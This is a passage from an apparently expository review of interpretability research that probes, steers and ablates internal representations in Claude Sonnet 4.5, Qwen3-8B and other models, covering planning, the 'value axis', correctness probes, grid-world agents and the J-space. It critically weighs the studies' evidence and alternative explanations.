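Two tasks appeared to be exceptions. In one, the model had to determine whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. In the other, it had to find the last digit of the largest sum obtainable from a list of numbers. Longer inputs lead to longer traces in both tasks, so a probe can predict trace length from input length. Predictions were poor in a third task, where the model had to determine whether a path connects two points, because trace length there depends on the path, which the model has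 not yet followed. A probe that predicts response length from the prompt may therefore be measuring the size of the problem rather than a plan for solving it.

The odd-or-even task also shows when the answer becomes available. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the adapter's predictions stayed at about 50% accuracy while the model counted the digits, then jumped to 97% after the last digit. For questions about common sense or general knowledge, hints of the answer appeared near the start, but they were less accurate than the model's answers when it was asked to respond without reasoning. Xu and colleagues interpret these hints as a rough impression of the answer rather than the result of a completed plan.

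The two studies do not necessarily conflict. The question may determine the length of a short answer, but the length of a long trace depends on mistakes and second attempts that have not happened yet.

Rhyming gives a clearer case of planning, because the future word constrains the words before it. The J-lens researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 the line "The soldier marched into the night," and read its internal state at the start of the next line. The readout included "fight", and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When they replaced "fight" with "light" in the internal state, the model ended the line with "morning light" instead of "coming fight".

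The swap changed both the rhyme and the word before it, and the new earlier word suits the new ending. The model was therefore choosing words to lead up to "light" before writing it. A change in the last word alone would show only that the state influences the rhyme when the model reaches it. Because the researchers made the swap at every token position, the result does not show whether the model chose the rhyme once and kept it or worked it out again at each word.

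### How much a model represents at once

In the count to five, words about introspection ranked near the top of the readout alongside the progress words. The earlier word-list experiment suggests that roughly six unrelated concepts can appear together. This number stayed level as the list grew, with newer words replacing older ones.

The model may still be able to recall a word after it drops out of the readout, because attention can retrieve information from the hidden state at the word's own position. The limit of about six therefore applies to what the J-lens can find at one position, not to everything the model could recall from the list.

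Many more words can appear in the readout when they all come from one category, but they also drop out when the list changes topic. The researchers used lists with four blocks of 20 words, with a different category for each block. Words from one category could stay in the readout long after the model had read them, but they disappeared within the first few words of the next block. In one example, colours followed eight animals, and a single colour displaced most of the animal words. The old words drop out because a new category arrives, not simply because more tokens have passed.

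Whether two silent tasks can share a position depends on what they require. The researchers asked the model to concentrate on citrus fruits and farm animals while it copied a sentence. At tokens where one of the two concepts appeared in the top ten, the other did too 46% of the time, compared with the 53% expected from prompts that gave each instruction separately, so the concepts hardly interfered with each other. When one task was a silent sum, as in the earlier arithmetic experiment, the two tasks rarely shared a token. This may be because a calculation needs more of the layers they share than keeping a concept active does.

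Instructions can also reduce what the model represents, depending on their wording. In the category and arithmetic tasks, a concept appeared in the readout much less often when the model was told it was irrelevant than when the prompt merely mentioned it. When the model was told not to think about the concept, it appeared about as often as it did after a plain mention.

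## Representations of whether the task is going well

In reinforcement learning, the value of a situation is the reward an agent can expect from that point on. Jiang and colleagues named their direction in Qwen3-8B the value axis because they think it represents something similar, the chance that the current strategy will reach its goal.

### Building the value axis

To find such a direction, the researchers needed text in which the chance of success jumps at a known point. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 300 conversations of the rule-guessing game described earlier, using 50 rules such as including a dash or naming a gemstone. They gave Claude the rule and a script in which the player pursues wrong guesses until a randomly chosen paragraph between the second and the sixth, then works out the rule and satisfies it on the first try from then on.

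The axis comes from the first paragraph after this discovery. Suppose the rule is to include a dash and the player writes "The train was late – so we walked home." The text satisfies the rule only once the dash appears. The axis is the difference between Qwen's average hidden states after and before that point, averaged over the set of conversations $C$:

$$v = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\left(\bar h^{\,c}_{\text{after}} - \bar h^{\,c}_{\text{before}}\right)$$

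To score a text $s$, they take the cosine of the angle between the axis and the hidden state at each token, and average over the tokens:

$$\text{val}(s) = \frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{t \in s}\cos(h_t, v)$$

The comparison is between tokens before and after the rule is met in the same paragraph, so the paragraph's topic and style largely cancel out. But the tokens after the rule is met always come later, so the axis could partly represent being near the end of a paragraph. It separated the two groups of tokens with an AUROC above 0.95 on 25 new rules, but those paragraphs have the same difference in position. Tests on other tasks are better evidence that the axis is related to success.

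Under the logit lens, the axis promotes Chinese expressions for "figure out a way", "go further" and "bonus points", which Jiang and colleagues highlight and interpret as encouragement. However, the two tokens it promotes most mean "other problems" and "omission".

### Confidence, backtracking and code

Qwen3-8B answered 455 problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and the researchers then asked it whether it thought each answer was correct. Readings along the axis were higher on "yes" than on "no". The average reading over the ten tokens before the reply already separated the problems on which the model usually said "yes" from the rest, with an AUROC above 0.75.

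The model also attempted each problem ten times. It used a backtracking phrase such as "wait" or "let me recheck" in 1,584 attempts and did not in 2,966. The attempts with backtracking had lower readings on average, and the reading dropped sharply just before the model backtracked. Because the drop came before the correction was written, it cannot be a response to the word "wait".

Across 225 programming problems, corrupted code gave lower readings on average for all four kinds of damage: logical bugs, syntax errors, shuffled lines and variable names shortened to single letters.

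To test whether the axis also influences behaviour, the researchers steered the model along it at layer 21.

| Behaviour | Sample | Steering towards high value | Steering towards low value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting that its answer will be correct | 400 partial AIME solutions, 10 replies each | More often | Less often |
| Backtracking | 425 AIME problems, 10 attempts each | Less often | More often |
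| Explaining its code | 225 problems, 10 solutions each | Fewer lines, comments and type hints | Longer solutions with rambling comments |

At several later layers, steering along that layer's own axis had the same effects. These results measure how confidently the model acts, not how often it is right. A model that stops checking its work will be more decisive even when its answer is wrong.

### What preference training does to the axis

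Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. Jiang and colleagues used it to train 50 versions of Qwen3-8B, each to pick one particular word, such as "accordion", from short lists. On average, the models picked their word 88% of the time, up from 27% before training.

The value axis changed too, though much less. The researchers put each listed word into the assistant's reply and measured which one gave the highest reading. The preferred word ranked highest in 36.2% of trials, up from a near-chance 21%. Training ten other models to avoid a word had a smaller effect. The avoided word ranked lowest in 27.3% of trials, up from 21.9%.

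The higher readings also appeared in ordinary sentences containing the preferred word, and even in unrelated work. When the researchers asked the models to use their preferred word in variable names, the code had fewer lines, comments and type hints, as it did when they steered the models towards high value. Control words had little effect, and words a model had learned to avoid had the opposite effect.

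### Is it value, confidence, fluency or sentiment?

When the researchers instead asked whether the answer was *incorrect*, "yes" had a lower value on the axis than "no", and steering towards high value made "yes" less common. If the axis represented agreement, "yes" would have a high value whatever the question. The result also distinguishes the axis from certainty in general, because a "yes" to this question can be just as certain as a "no" but implies a lower chance of success.

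The difference found for backtracking remained when the researchers controlled for length. Attempts with backtracking tend to be longer, so the researchers compared attempts within bands of 500 tokens, using only those long enough to reach each band.

Fluency is harder to rule out, because on code the axis seems to respond at least partly to how readable the text is. Shortening variable names does not make a program less correct, but it lowered the readings more clearly than bugs did. The gap was 1.05 standard deviations for shuffled lines, 0.69 for shortened names, and smaller for bugs and syntax errors. The lower readings for buggy code still suggest that the axis represents more than fluency, since a logical bug leaves code looking much the same.

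As their main control for whether the value axis measures how much the model likes something, Jiang and colleagues use a second direction, which they call the boundary axis. It is the difference between the first paragraph after the discovery and the paragraph in which the discovery happens, before the player has received any positive feedback. In ten of the preference-trained models, the boundary axis ranked the preferred word highest more often after training, both in the user's message and in the assistant's reply. The value axis's rate rose from 24.1% to 35.9% in the reply but barely changed in the user's message (19.3% to 20.2%). Steering a listed word in the user's message along the boundary axis also made the model choose that word more often, while steering along the value axis did not. The researchers conclude that the boundary axis represents how good something is, and the value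 axis represents how confident the assistant is in its own course.

Even with this control, the value axis could reflect the mood of the assistant's own text. In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, researchers trained models with rewards and punishments in a maze. The direction for punishment promoted words for failure and impossibility, but also aligned with concepts of negative emotion. According to *desiderata for functional welfare experiments on llms*, steering along this axis changes sentiment, confidence and backtracking together. Jiang and colleagues consider the two axes related, so the value axis may partly represent sentiment. Researchers could test this by having a model write a bleak story well, which should combine high value with negative sentiment.

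Readings on ordinary user requests are also ambiguous. Among about 57,000 chatbot requests, 33% of the highest-scoring quarter asked the model to extract information from a supplied text, compared with none of the lowest-scoring quarter. The lowest-scoring requests included "is Taiwan China?" and a request for a one-paragraph synopsis of *Swan Lake*, though the synopsis is not especially hard to write. Perhaps open-ended requests score low because success is less clearly defined. The base model showed no such pattern, so post-training seems to have shaped what the axis responds to.

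Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic data may have added spurious components to the axis, and that they mainly studied one model. Most of their checks compare the axis with the model's behaviour or its own assessment of its answer, but an estimate of value should also predict whether the answer will be correct.

### Predicting whether an answer is right

Reasoning models often reach an answer, question it and try again, so a trace can contain several intermediate answers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, split traces at phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively" and had another model grade each intermediate answer. They trained small probes on the last layer's hidden state at the end of each segment.

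Probes on a reasoning model based on Llama-8B had an AUROC of 0.84 on the MATH dataset and 0.67 on logic puzzles. The MATH probe was also well calibrated: its probabilities were off by 3 percentage points on average. It worked about as well on GSM8K, but a probe trained on GSM8K had an AUROC of only 0.56 on the logic puzzles. Probes on a Llama model without reasoning training did much worse.

The probes could also predict correctness before the model had written the answer. Their accuracy was 79% at the end of a segment and 14% lower a tenth of the way through. These figures are hard to interpret because about 77% of this model's intermediate answers were correct, so always guessing "correct" would be nearly as accurate. The AUROC is more informative because it does not depend on how common correct answers are.

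Zhang and colleagues then stopped the model as soon as the probe put the probability that an answer was correct above 0.85. This reduced token use by about 24%, and accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 88.6% without early stopping. They conclude that the model represents correctness but does not use this information efficiently.

In *ChainSearch*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) object that the study used only the last layer and did not test the effect of editing the states. They also point out that MATH was public before the models were trained, so the probe may partly detect memorised answers. Parts of the analysis also left out unfinished traces. When Nwadike and colleagues ran one of the same models on the 2025 AIME problems, 56.7% of its traces exceeded the study's 10,000-token limit for early stopping.

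A more basic concern is that the text alone may show whether an answer is right. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe on Qwen3 models with a classifier that saw only eleven features of the text, such as sentence length and how often the model backtracked. The probe's AUROC was 0.81 for both model sizes, and the classifier's was 0.78 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.77 for the 8-billion one. Most of what the probe could predict could therefore also be predicted from simple features of the text.

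The hidden states may have a larger advantage early on, when there is little text to judge. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested this 48 tokens into the reasoning, using answers the model had not yet stated. A probe on the hidden states had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for surface features and 0.641 for a word-based classifier that also saw the prompt. However, a fine-tuned language model predicted better than the word-based classifier from the same text, and the hidden states did not clearly beat every such text-based model when predicting across different questions.

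Subhnil and colleagues also estimated value directly by restarting the models from many points in failed traces, usually eight or more times per point, and counting how often the new attempts succeeded. In some traces, the models could still reach a correct answer throughout, while in others a single step made the trace practically unrecoverable. For the larger model, the probe trained on final answers gave at least an even chance of being correct to 81% of the unrecoverable traces and 47% of the recoverable ones.

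That order is backwards for an estimate of value. A second probe on the same layers, trained partly on the success rates of the restarts, reversed it. A probe's training affects even which failures look worse, so we cannot treat its score as the model's own estimate. No single probe tested located the fatal step more accurately than a rule based only on the length of the trace.

In an artificial task, researchers can calculate exactly whether success is still possible. Nwadike and colleagues trained a 3-million-parameter model on a puzzle that involves combining six numbers to reach a target, with the option of returning to an earlier state. By the end of a trace, probes predicted with an AUROC of about 0.94 whether the final answer would be correct.

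Steering along these directions did not reliably improve the model's answers. In tests on 256 puzzles, the best settings for attention heads corrected five wrong answers but made three or four correct ones wrong. Even vectors optimised to make correct answers more likely gave no consistent improvement. This is not surprising if the directions represent an estimate of how well the task is going, since raising the estimate does not improve the moves. It also fits the value-axis results, which showed changes in confidence and checking.

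In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied a model trained on a similar number puzzle. They found weights associated with words such as "success" and "incorrect", and disabling as few as three attention heads could stop the model from verifying its answers.

### What a grid-world agent represents

Whether a task is going well for an agent depends on where the agent is, where the goal is and what the agent plans to do. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to decode all three from GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The model saw a complete text map of a grid and chose one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 cells, with varying numbers of walls.

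Before the model began to reason, a non-linear probe could correctly classify about 70% of the cells as wall, empty, agent or goal. The outer wall makes this accuracy easier to reach, because it alone fills 24 of the 49 cells in the smallest grids. The probe picked the exact cell of the agent or the goal about 80% of the time in those grids and 20 to 40% of the time in the largest. Its errors were usually around two steps or less.

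A linear probe did much worse, identifying between 20% and 39% of cells depending on grid size. Arghal and colleagues take this to mean that the model represents the map non-linearly, but the probe's design offers a simpler explanation. The probe received the hidden state and a cell's coordinates. A linear probe can only add their contributions, so the hidden state shifts the score for "goal" by the same amount in every cell. Such a probe could not read a map even if the model had a separate direction for the contents of each cell.

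The plan was harder to decode than the map. A decoder that predicted the next ten moves at once got the first move right 40% of the time before the model's reasoning and 54% after it, compared with 25% for random guessing. It got all of the first four moves right 13% of the time before reasoning and 9% after, compared with 0.4% for guessing. Accuracy for the map also fell, from 75% to 60%. Reasoning seems to make the next move easier to decode but the map and the later moves harder.

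Some of the agent's mistakes may come from a faulty internal map. Depending on the size of the grid, 42 to 74% of the moves that were wrong on the real map would have been right on the decoded one. With only four possible moves, some of these matches would occur by chance. The researchers did not edit the decoded map to see whether the moves changed, and they leave causal tests to future work.

Other agents choose bad moves even when their hidden states contain enough information to pick a better one. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B and two Qwen2.5 models on 5 × 5 grids that revealed only the cells next to the agent. A linear readout recovered the observed part of the map with very high accuracy, which is further reason to doubt that such maps are non-linear.

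The researchers also trained linear probes to rate each possible move by the remaining distance to the goal, given what the agent had seen so far. In 34 to 58% of situations, depending on the model, the probe picked the best move and the model did not. The reverse happened in less than 2%. The probes did well even when the agent had to go round an obstacle, so they were not relying only on the straight-line direction to the goal. But the probes were trained on correct distances, whereas the models had only a prompt, so part of the gap between probe and model may reflect what the probes learned.

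Steering along the probe's direction had little consistent effect on the models' choices. Luo and colleagues had more success with an edit learned from how hidden states change when a cell switches between free and blocked. Combined with the probe's choice of move, this edit raised the smaller Qwen model's success rate from 14% to 30% on 100 new grids. The other two models gained 6 and 9 percentage points.

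### "Repeat", "BUT" and "damn" in the J-lens

J-lens readouts can also show how a model responds to good and bad outcomes. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a prompt containing a series of choices between A and B that ended in A. The prompt included a statement that the latest outcome had made the model happy or sad, and an instruction to consider whether to repeat or switch its choice. At the end of the prompt, the J-lens showed "repeat" and "continuation" after the happy outcome, and "switch" and "change" after the sad one.

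The strategy words are not unwritten concepts, because both appeared in the prompt. But a hidden state that merely echoed the prompt should have included both. The researchers then swapped the strategy words between the two hidden states. Claude's choice changed from A to B after the happy outcome and from B to A after the sad one, so later layers were using the strategy. The test shows only how Claude acts on an evaluation, not how it forms one, because the prompt had already specified how Claude should feel about the outcome.

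In another experiment, Claude seems to object to its own reply. The researchers asked it to choose between pairs of outcomes with no obvious right answer, such as better animal welfare and lower food costs. They then wrote the start of its reply, giving the option it had not preferred. Immediately after "Option A" or "Option B", "BUT" in capitals appeared strongly in the J-lens readout. It was much weaker in the base model, and also when the reply began with Claude's preferred option, a factual error, or a choice that clearly did not suit a person described in the question.

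After the option it did not prefer, Claude went on to argue for that option in 88% of cases and ended its turn in 11%. In the one remaining case, it backtracked only to say that it had no preferences. This behaviour does not fit the explanation that "BUT" appeared because the model was about to contradict itself. After factual errors and unsuitable choices, where "BUT" was weaker, Claude corrected itself or ended its turn in nearly every case. Words such as "false" and "despite" also appeared after those errors, so only "BUT" was specific to Claude's own preferences.

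The last case is a failure that the text does not show. The researchers told Claude to copy a sentence without thinking about a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Claude copied the sentence perfectly, but "bridge" still appeared in the readout, along with "damn". They repeated this with 40 concepts and counted the trials in which "damn", or a word beginning with "fail", reached the top five at any copied token.

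| Word in the readout | Post-trained model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| "damn" | 82% of trials | 30% of trials |
| A word beginning with "fail" | 93% of trials | 17% of trials |

None of these words appeared in either model when the instruction was to think about the concept. The researchers tentatively interpret them as a sign that the model is monitoring its own thinking, but consider this more speculative than their other examples of self-monitoring. They have not shown that the words result from failing to suppress the thought, because the instruction itself could produce them. Suppression failed in nearly every trial, so there were too few successes to compare. Prompts on which suppression succeeds about half the time would allow a fairer test. If failure causes the words, "damn" should be more common in the trials where the forbidden concept appears.

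## When a representation is used and when it is only present

"Damn" appeared in the readout while Claude copied the sentence correctly, so whatever the word represents may not have influenced the copying. The same is true of any readout, because the J-lens reflects averages over many texts. In a particular text, later layers may not use a word's direction, or may get the same information from another part of the hidden state.

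The Anthropic researchers tested when Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses a concept that the J-lens shows. They gave the model the same text with several tasks that all depend on one fact about the text. For each task, they checked whether the fact appeared in the readout and whether swapping it for another fact changed the model's answer.

### One Spanish passage, several tasks

In the first experiment, the fact was the language of a short prose passage, which was obvious from the text but never named. The researchers asked Claude to name the language, answer questions that depended on it, or continue the passage. In another task, they inserted a French sentence into the Spanish passage and asked whether the passage switched languages. They then swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the hidden states at the tokens of the question.

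| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches languages | Yes | Yes |

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports the same pattern across eight passages. The answers to the first four questions changed to match the swap on essentially every trial, while the last two tasks were largely unaffected. "Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often in every task, so the readouts alone could not have shown which tasks depended on it.

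The last row is surprising. If Claude detected the French sentence by comparing it with the language named in its J-space, the swap should have hidden the switch, because both would now be French. Claude still noticed it, so it was probably comparing something else. A general tendency to answer "yes" would also produce this result. Running the same swap on passages with no inserted sentence would help rule that out.

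*J-Space* interprets the experiment as showing that the model has at least two routes for using the same fact. One supports automatic language processing. The other makes the language available for reporting and reasoning, and the swap disrupts only this route.

The researchers changed the hidden states at the question but not at the passage. When Claude continues the text, attention can pick up the language from the Spanish words themselves, where any J-space representation of "Spanish" is still intact. The result therefore shows that the continuation does not depend on "Spanish" at the question tokens, but it may use the J-space elsewhere.

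### A count that appears only on request

The researchers covered every token position in a second experiment, on line length. They showed Claude a passage with lines of a fixed width and gave it one of three tasks: continue the text, say how many characters a line has, or give the first letter of that number. The swap replaced every count in the forties with the corresponding count in the sixties. These are the results for one passage.

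| Task | Positions with a number in the readout | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | 0 | Breaks lines at about the right width | Breaks lines at the same width |
| Give the number of characters | 20 | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the number | More than 20 | F | S |

Across 11 passages, Claude did all three tasks correctly on nearly every trial. Numbers almost never appeared in the readout when Claude only had to continue the text, and appeared most often when it had to give the first letter. The answers to the two questions reliably changed to match the swap, but the line breaks did not.

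The first-letter question gives the strongest evidence that Claude uses the number. Neither the prompt nor the answer contains the number, so the readout cannot just be showing what Claude is about to say. But the letters are not very specific, since F fits both the forties and fifties, and S fits both the sixties and seventies. The swap was also slightly inaccurate in the second task, where an exact replacement would have turned 46 into 66.

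The unchanged line breaks are weaker evidence than they look, because the swap has hardly anything to exchange if the hidden state contains almost none of either set of numbers. In that row, Claude broke the lines correctly with no number in the readout. This result is more informative, because Claude must have been tracking the width in a form that the J-lens does not show, such as the curve that Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A question about the count makes the model represent it as a number word as well.

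The J-lens misses the character count, one of the best-understood progress representations, when the model uses it for its usual purpose, so a missing readout is poor evidence that a model has stopped tracking its progress. "Halfway" appeared in the readout during the count to five, but the researchers report no swap or ablation to test whether Claude used it. Counting to five is so familiar that Claude might do it equally well without "halfway", and might need the concept only if someone asked how far it had got.

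### Properties that guide a prediction without being named

The "adjective" example described earlier comes from a set of paired questions. In each pair, Claude reads the same passage twice, once after being asked to predict the next word and once after being asked to name a property of the text. Predicting the next word depends on that property but does not require naming it.

When Claude had to predict the next word in a passage about past events, "past" never appeared in the readout. It did appear if Claude was asked when the events took place. The results were similar for British or American spelling, formality, singular or plural, and tone. When Claude had to predict the next word, the property's name appeared at few or no positions in the passage, but the predictions were always consistent with the property. For example, Claude continued the passage in British spelling with "colour".

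Part of this difference could come from the question itself, because asking for a part of speech might bring several parts of speech to the top of the readout, including the right one. Comparing "adjective" with "noun" and "verb" at the same positions would show how much of the effect is specific to the passage. This possibility does not affect the other finding, that Claude can use a property whose name is far from the top of the readout.

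The reverse also happens: a name can enter the readout although the text does not have the property. The researchers told Claude to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python. They did the same for verb tense, part of speech and capital letters, with 24 texts for each property. They took two measurements:

- The J-lens reading for the property's name typically rose by several standard deviations.
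- A difference-of-means probe for the property, with its J-space component removed, moved by no more than about one standard deviation. Texts that really had the property moved it by three to six.

The instruction therefore changed which property the J-space represented, but the rest of the representation still described the actual text. Someone who sees "python" in a readout can't tell from that word alone whether the model is reading Python or has only been asked to imagine it.

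### Which part of a representation carries the effect

A concept can be represented both inside and outside the J-space, so the researchers tested which part of the representation the model reasons with. They first had to find each concept without the J-lens, because a concept found with the lens would already lie in the J-space.

They did this for the hidden intermediate steps in factual questions. To get a vector for "China", they averaged the hidden states over prompts that hint at China in different ways and ask different things about it, then subtracted the average over all the intermediate concepts. Finally, they approximated this vector with up to 25 J-lens vectors. The approximation was the J-space part, and the rest was the remainder.

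The J-space part typically explained only 10 to 15% of the vector's variance. If it explains 12%, it is about 0.35 times as long as the whole vector, and the remainder is about 0.94 times as long. The researchers swapped each part for the corresponding part of another concept's vector and counted how often the new concept's answer became Claude's top prediction.

| What the researchers swapped | Share of 90 prompts where the answer changed as intended |
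|---|---|
| J-lens vectors for the two names | 60% |
| J-space part | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 6% |

The last row tests whether the remainder works through the J-space. Later layers could use the remainder of "China" to rebuild the concept in the J-space, where other layers could then read it. To block this, the researchers recorded the strengths of the concept's J-lens vectors in a normal run and reset them to those values after swapping the remainder. This removed more than three quarters of the remainder's effect, so most of the effect had passed through the J-space.

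Holding the J-space fixed prevents the remainder from acting through it, but also keeps the original concept in place. If the original concept is France and the remainder is swapped to represent China, the J-space still represents France. A similar conflict arises when the J-space part is swapped alone, since the remainder still represents France at the point of the edit. The J-space part is much smaller than the remainder, yet swapping it alone shifted the output to the new concept on 61% of prompts.

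The earlier experiment in which Claude named an item it had thought of gave a similar result. Swapping the remainder had only a small effect, and holding the J-space fixed eliminated that effect.

In a forum comment, Viswanath describes a similar test that compares the model's reports with those of a natural-language autoencoder (NLA). When Viswanath added known concepts to the hidden state, the model named only those inside the J-space, while the NLA also described those outside it. The NLA reported no concept in any of the four control conditions. The model's ability to report a concept changed gradually as Viswanath varied how much of the state counted as J-space, which suggests the boundary is not sharp. A forum comment is weak evidence, and the concepts were added artificially, but the result fits the idea that a hidden state can contain information the model doesn't report.

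The J-space may have an advantage in all these tests because of how researchers find it. In the collection by Dehaene and colleagues, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long point out that the J-lens selects directions for their effect on what the model says. So we should expect those directions to have unusually large effects inside the model as well. This selection does not fully explain the result, because it is based on how likely the model is to say "China", while the test measures whether the model gives China's capital or some other fact about China.

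Butlin and three co-authors raise this point mainly against the larger conclusion that the J-space is one shared system. Directions that affect the output through many separate mechanisms would all show up in the J-lens, even if they had little else in common. The swap experiments do not settle whether the J-space is one system, because each swap tests only one concept.

### One country and many questions

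If many parts of a model read the same representation, a single edit to it should change the answers to different questions about the concept it represents. The researchers tested this with prompts that name a country and ask for a fact about it. Replacing "France" with "China" in the J-space changed Claude's answer for the capital from Paris to Beijing, for the language from French to Chinese, and for the continent from Europe to Asia. Anthropic adds that the answer for the currency changed to the yuan. Because "France" is in the prompt, this tests how Claude uses a concept rather than whether it recognises one that is never written.

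This result shows that editing one direction is enough to change the answers to several kinds of question, whether or not the model stores the country only once. Anthropic also takes it as evidence that Claude does not keep a separate copy of the country for each type of question, because if it did, one edit could have changed only one answer. That inference is too strong. A J-lens vector is an average over many contexts, so the vector for "France" could overlap with several separate copies and change them all.

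A larger version used countries, months, animals and number words, with four items and four kinds of question in each category. Each item can replace any of the other three, which gives 12 swaps per kind of question and 192 in total. The intended answer became the top prediction in 76 of them.

How often the swaps worked depended heavily on the category. They worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries and in none of 48 for number words. They worked some of the time for months and rarely for animals, with 34 successes in 96 trials across the two categories.

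Some swaps probably failed because they were too weak. In most failures, Claude's top answer was still the correct one for the original item, and the intended answer often appeared further down the list. Doubling the strength of the swap raised the number of successes from 76 to 101.

The swap's success also depended on how strongly the J-space represented the original item before the edit. The researchers measured this as the cosine similarity between the hidden state and the item's J-lens vector. Countries had the highest values and number words the lowest, which fits both earlier explanations. Claude may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or its representation of a number may not line up with the J-lens vector for the number's name. In either case, the swap would not change the representation that the calculation uses.

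The problem does not affect all numbers. In other experiments, swaps changed the answer when the number was 21 or 42 in the middle of a sum, and when it was the length of a line. Those numbers were larger, and Claude had worked them out itself, whereas here the prompt supplied the number. Testing small numbers that Claude has to work out, such as the number of sides of a square, would show which difference matters.

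Neel Nanda, also writing in the collection by Dehaene and colleagues, gives a reason the first explanation is plausible. A consistent direction for a concept is useful to a model if many circuits produce it and many others read it. If only one circuit reads what another produces, the two can use a format that no other circuit shares. Simple relations between small numbers are common enough in text that a model might have learned dedicated circuits for them.

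For countries, a small group of attention heads that copy J-space content from one position to others may help make the concept widely available. When researchers added a concept to Claude's hidden state, Claude reported it in 54% of trials. This fell to 9% when they disabled the 1% of heads in the middle layers that copied J-space content most strongly and faithfully. Disabling the same number of random heads did not reduce the rate. In ordinary text, disabling the selected heads changed the top prediction at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads. The result partly answers the objection by Butlin and colleagues because it points to a shared mechanism, though they consider the evidence for such mechanisms inconclusive so far.

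### What Claude can do without the J-space

The researchers also removed most of the J-space at once. At every position in a range of layers, they removed the hidden state's components along the ten most active J-lens vectors. They kept the vectors for the ten most likely next tokens, because removing those would have stopped Claude from giving its answer even if it had worked the answer out. The light, medium and heavy versions of the ablation differed in how many layers they covered.

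The heavy version reduced accuracy on factual questions with a hidden intermediate step from near perfect to near zero. It changed predictions of ordinary text much less. Where those predictions did change, the original had depended on something Claude had worked out from the context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. Claude usually gave a fluent but generic continuation instead.

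The researchers then compared Sonnet 4.5's performance on fourteen tasks with and without the J-space. They used an intact Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, as a reference.

| Result of the ablation | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or no loss, even with the heavy version | Multiple-choice exam questions; finding the odd one out; finding an answer in a passage; judging sentiment; judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
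| Falls well below intact Haiku 4.5 | Decoding a Caesar cipher; completing analogies; summarising; trivia; multi-step factual questions; translation; writing sonnets |
| Much smaller loss if Claude writes out its steps | School mathematics problems, answered directly or with written reasoning |

Written reasoning protects the mathematics from the ablation because the text can hold intermediate results, leaving fewer hidden values to destroy. To answer (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 directly, Claude has to keep 21 and then 42 in its hidden state until it reaches 49. If it writes "4 + 17 = 21", it can read the 21 from the text, and the next step is a single multiplication.

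The researchers divide the other tasks into those that need only shallow classification, comparison or recall and those that require Claude to infer something and generate text from it. The trivia result fits this division badly because trivia questions are largely factual recall, and both the researchers and Anthropic's summary list simple factual recall among the things that do not need the J-space. Models have also practised translation extensively.

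Another possible explanation is the form of the answer. In the tasks Claude could still do after the ablation, it could choose from a few options or copy words from the prompt, whereas the tasks where its performance collapsed usually required words that weren't in the prompt. The ablation spares the likely next tokens but not later words in the answer, so it may be removing part of the answer along with the reasoning that leads to it. Asking the same trivia questions in multiple-choice and open form would distinguish between the two explanations.

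In another experiment, the effect of removing a concept depended on both the task and the layer. The researchers used sentences that imply a country without naming it, such as France for a trip with croissants and the Louvre. They asked Claude to name either that country or a different one, using 63 examples on which it normally did both correctly. Removing "France" in the late middle layers made Claude less likely to say it in either case, as we would expect if those layers prepare the output.

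Removing the vector for France in the early middle layers hardly affected Claude's ability to name the country, but it made Claude about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to avoid it. Removing another country's vector with the same strength had a much smaller effect. Claude apparently needs the early representation to know which answer to avoid. If the researchers had only asked Claude to name the country, the removal would have seemed to have no effect.

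Dehaene and Naccache suggested testing whether the J-space also matters for holding information across a gap. In one version, every sequence that begins with "violin" ends with "river", and the number of words between them varies. In a preliminary result they describe, removing the J-space impaired predictions across longer gaps but not when the two words were adjacent. Both cases use the same mapping from "violin" to "river", so the difference is harder to attribute to the kind of answer required.

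### Is "automatic" just a name for the result?

The researchers conclude that Claude uses the J-space for flexible processing and largely bypasses it for automatic processing. They describe processing as flexible when the model passes an intermediate result to whichever operation the context requires. For example, after the model identifies a language, it can tell only from the question whether to use it to find an author, a currency or a greeting. When the model continues a Spanish text, it always uses the language in the same way, so it can rely on a dedicated circuit.

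The researchers also propose using independence from the J-space as a working definition of "automatic". This makes the claim that automatic tasks do not need the J-space true by definition, whatever the experiments find, although the individual results still stand. For example, translation collapsed under the ablation, and we can call it flexible because the model has to generate new text. If it had survived, we could have called it automatic because it is well practised.

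To test the rule, one could classify the tasks before running the ablation, using a measure that does not involve the J-lens. This could be how often a task appears in the training data, or how many different operations use the same intermediate result. The researchers acknowledge that they chose tasks for which the distinction seemed clear, and that they can't predict whether an arbitrary task will need the J-space.

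Training offers a more direct test of whether practice makes processing automatic. Researchers could take a question that depends on the J-space, such as how many legs an unnamed animal has, and train a model on thousands of examples in the same form. If it does, swapping the animal in the J-space should gradually stop changing the answer about legs, but it should still change the answer to a new question about the animal's diet.

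## Replications, failed replications and disputed readings

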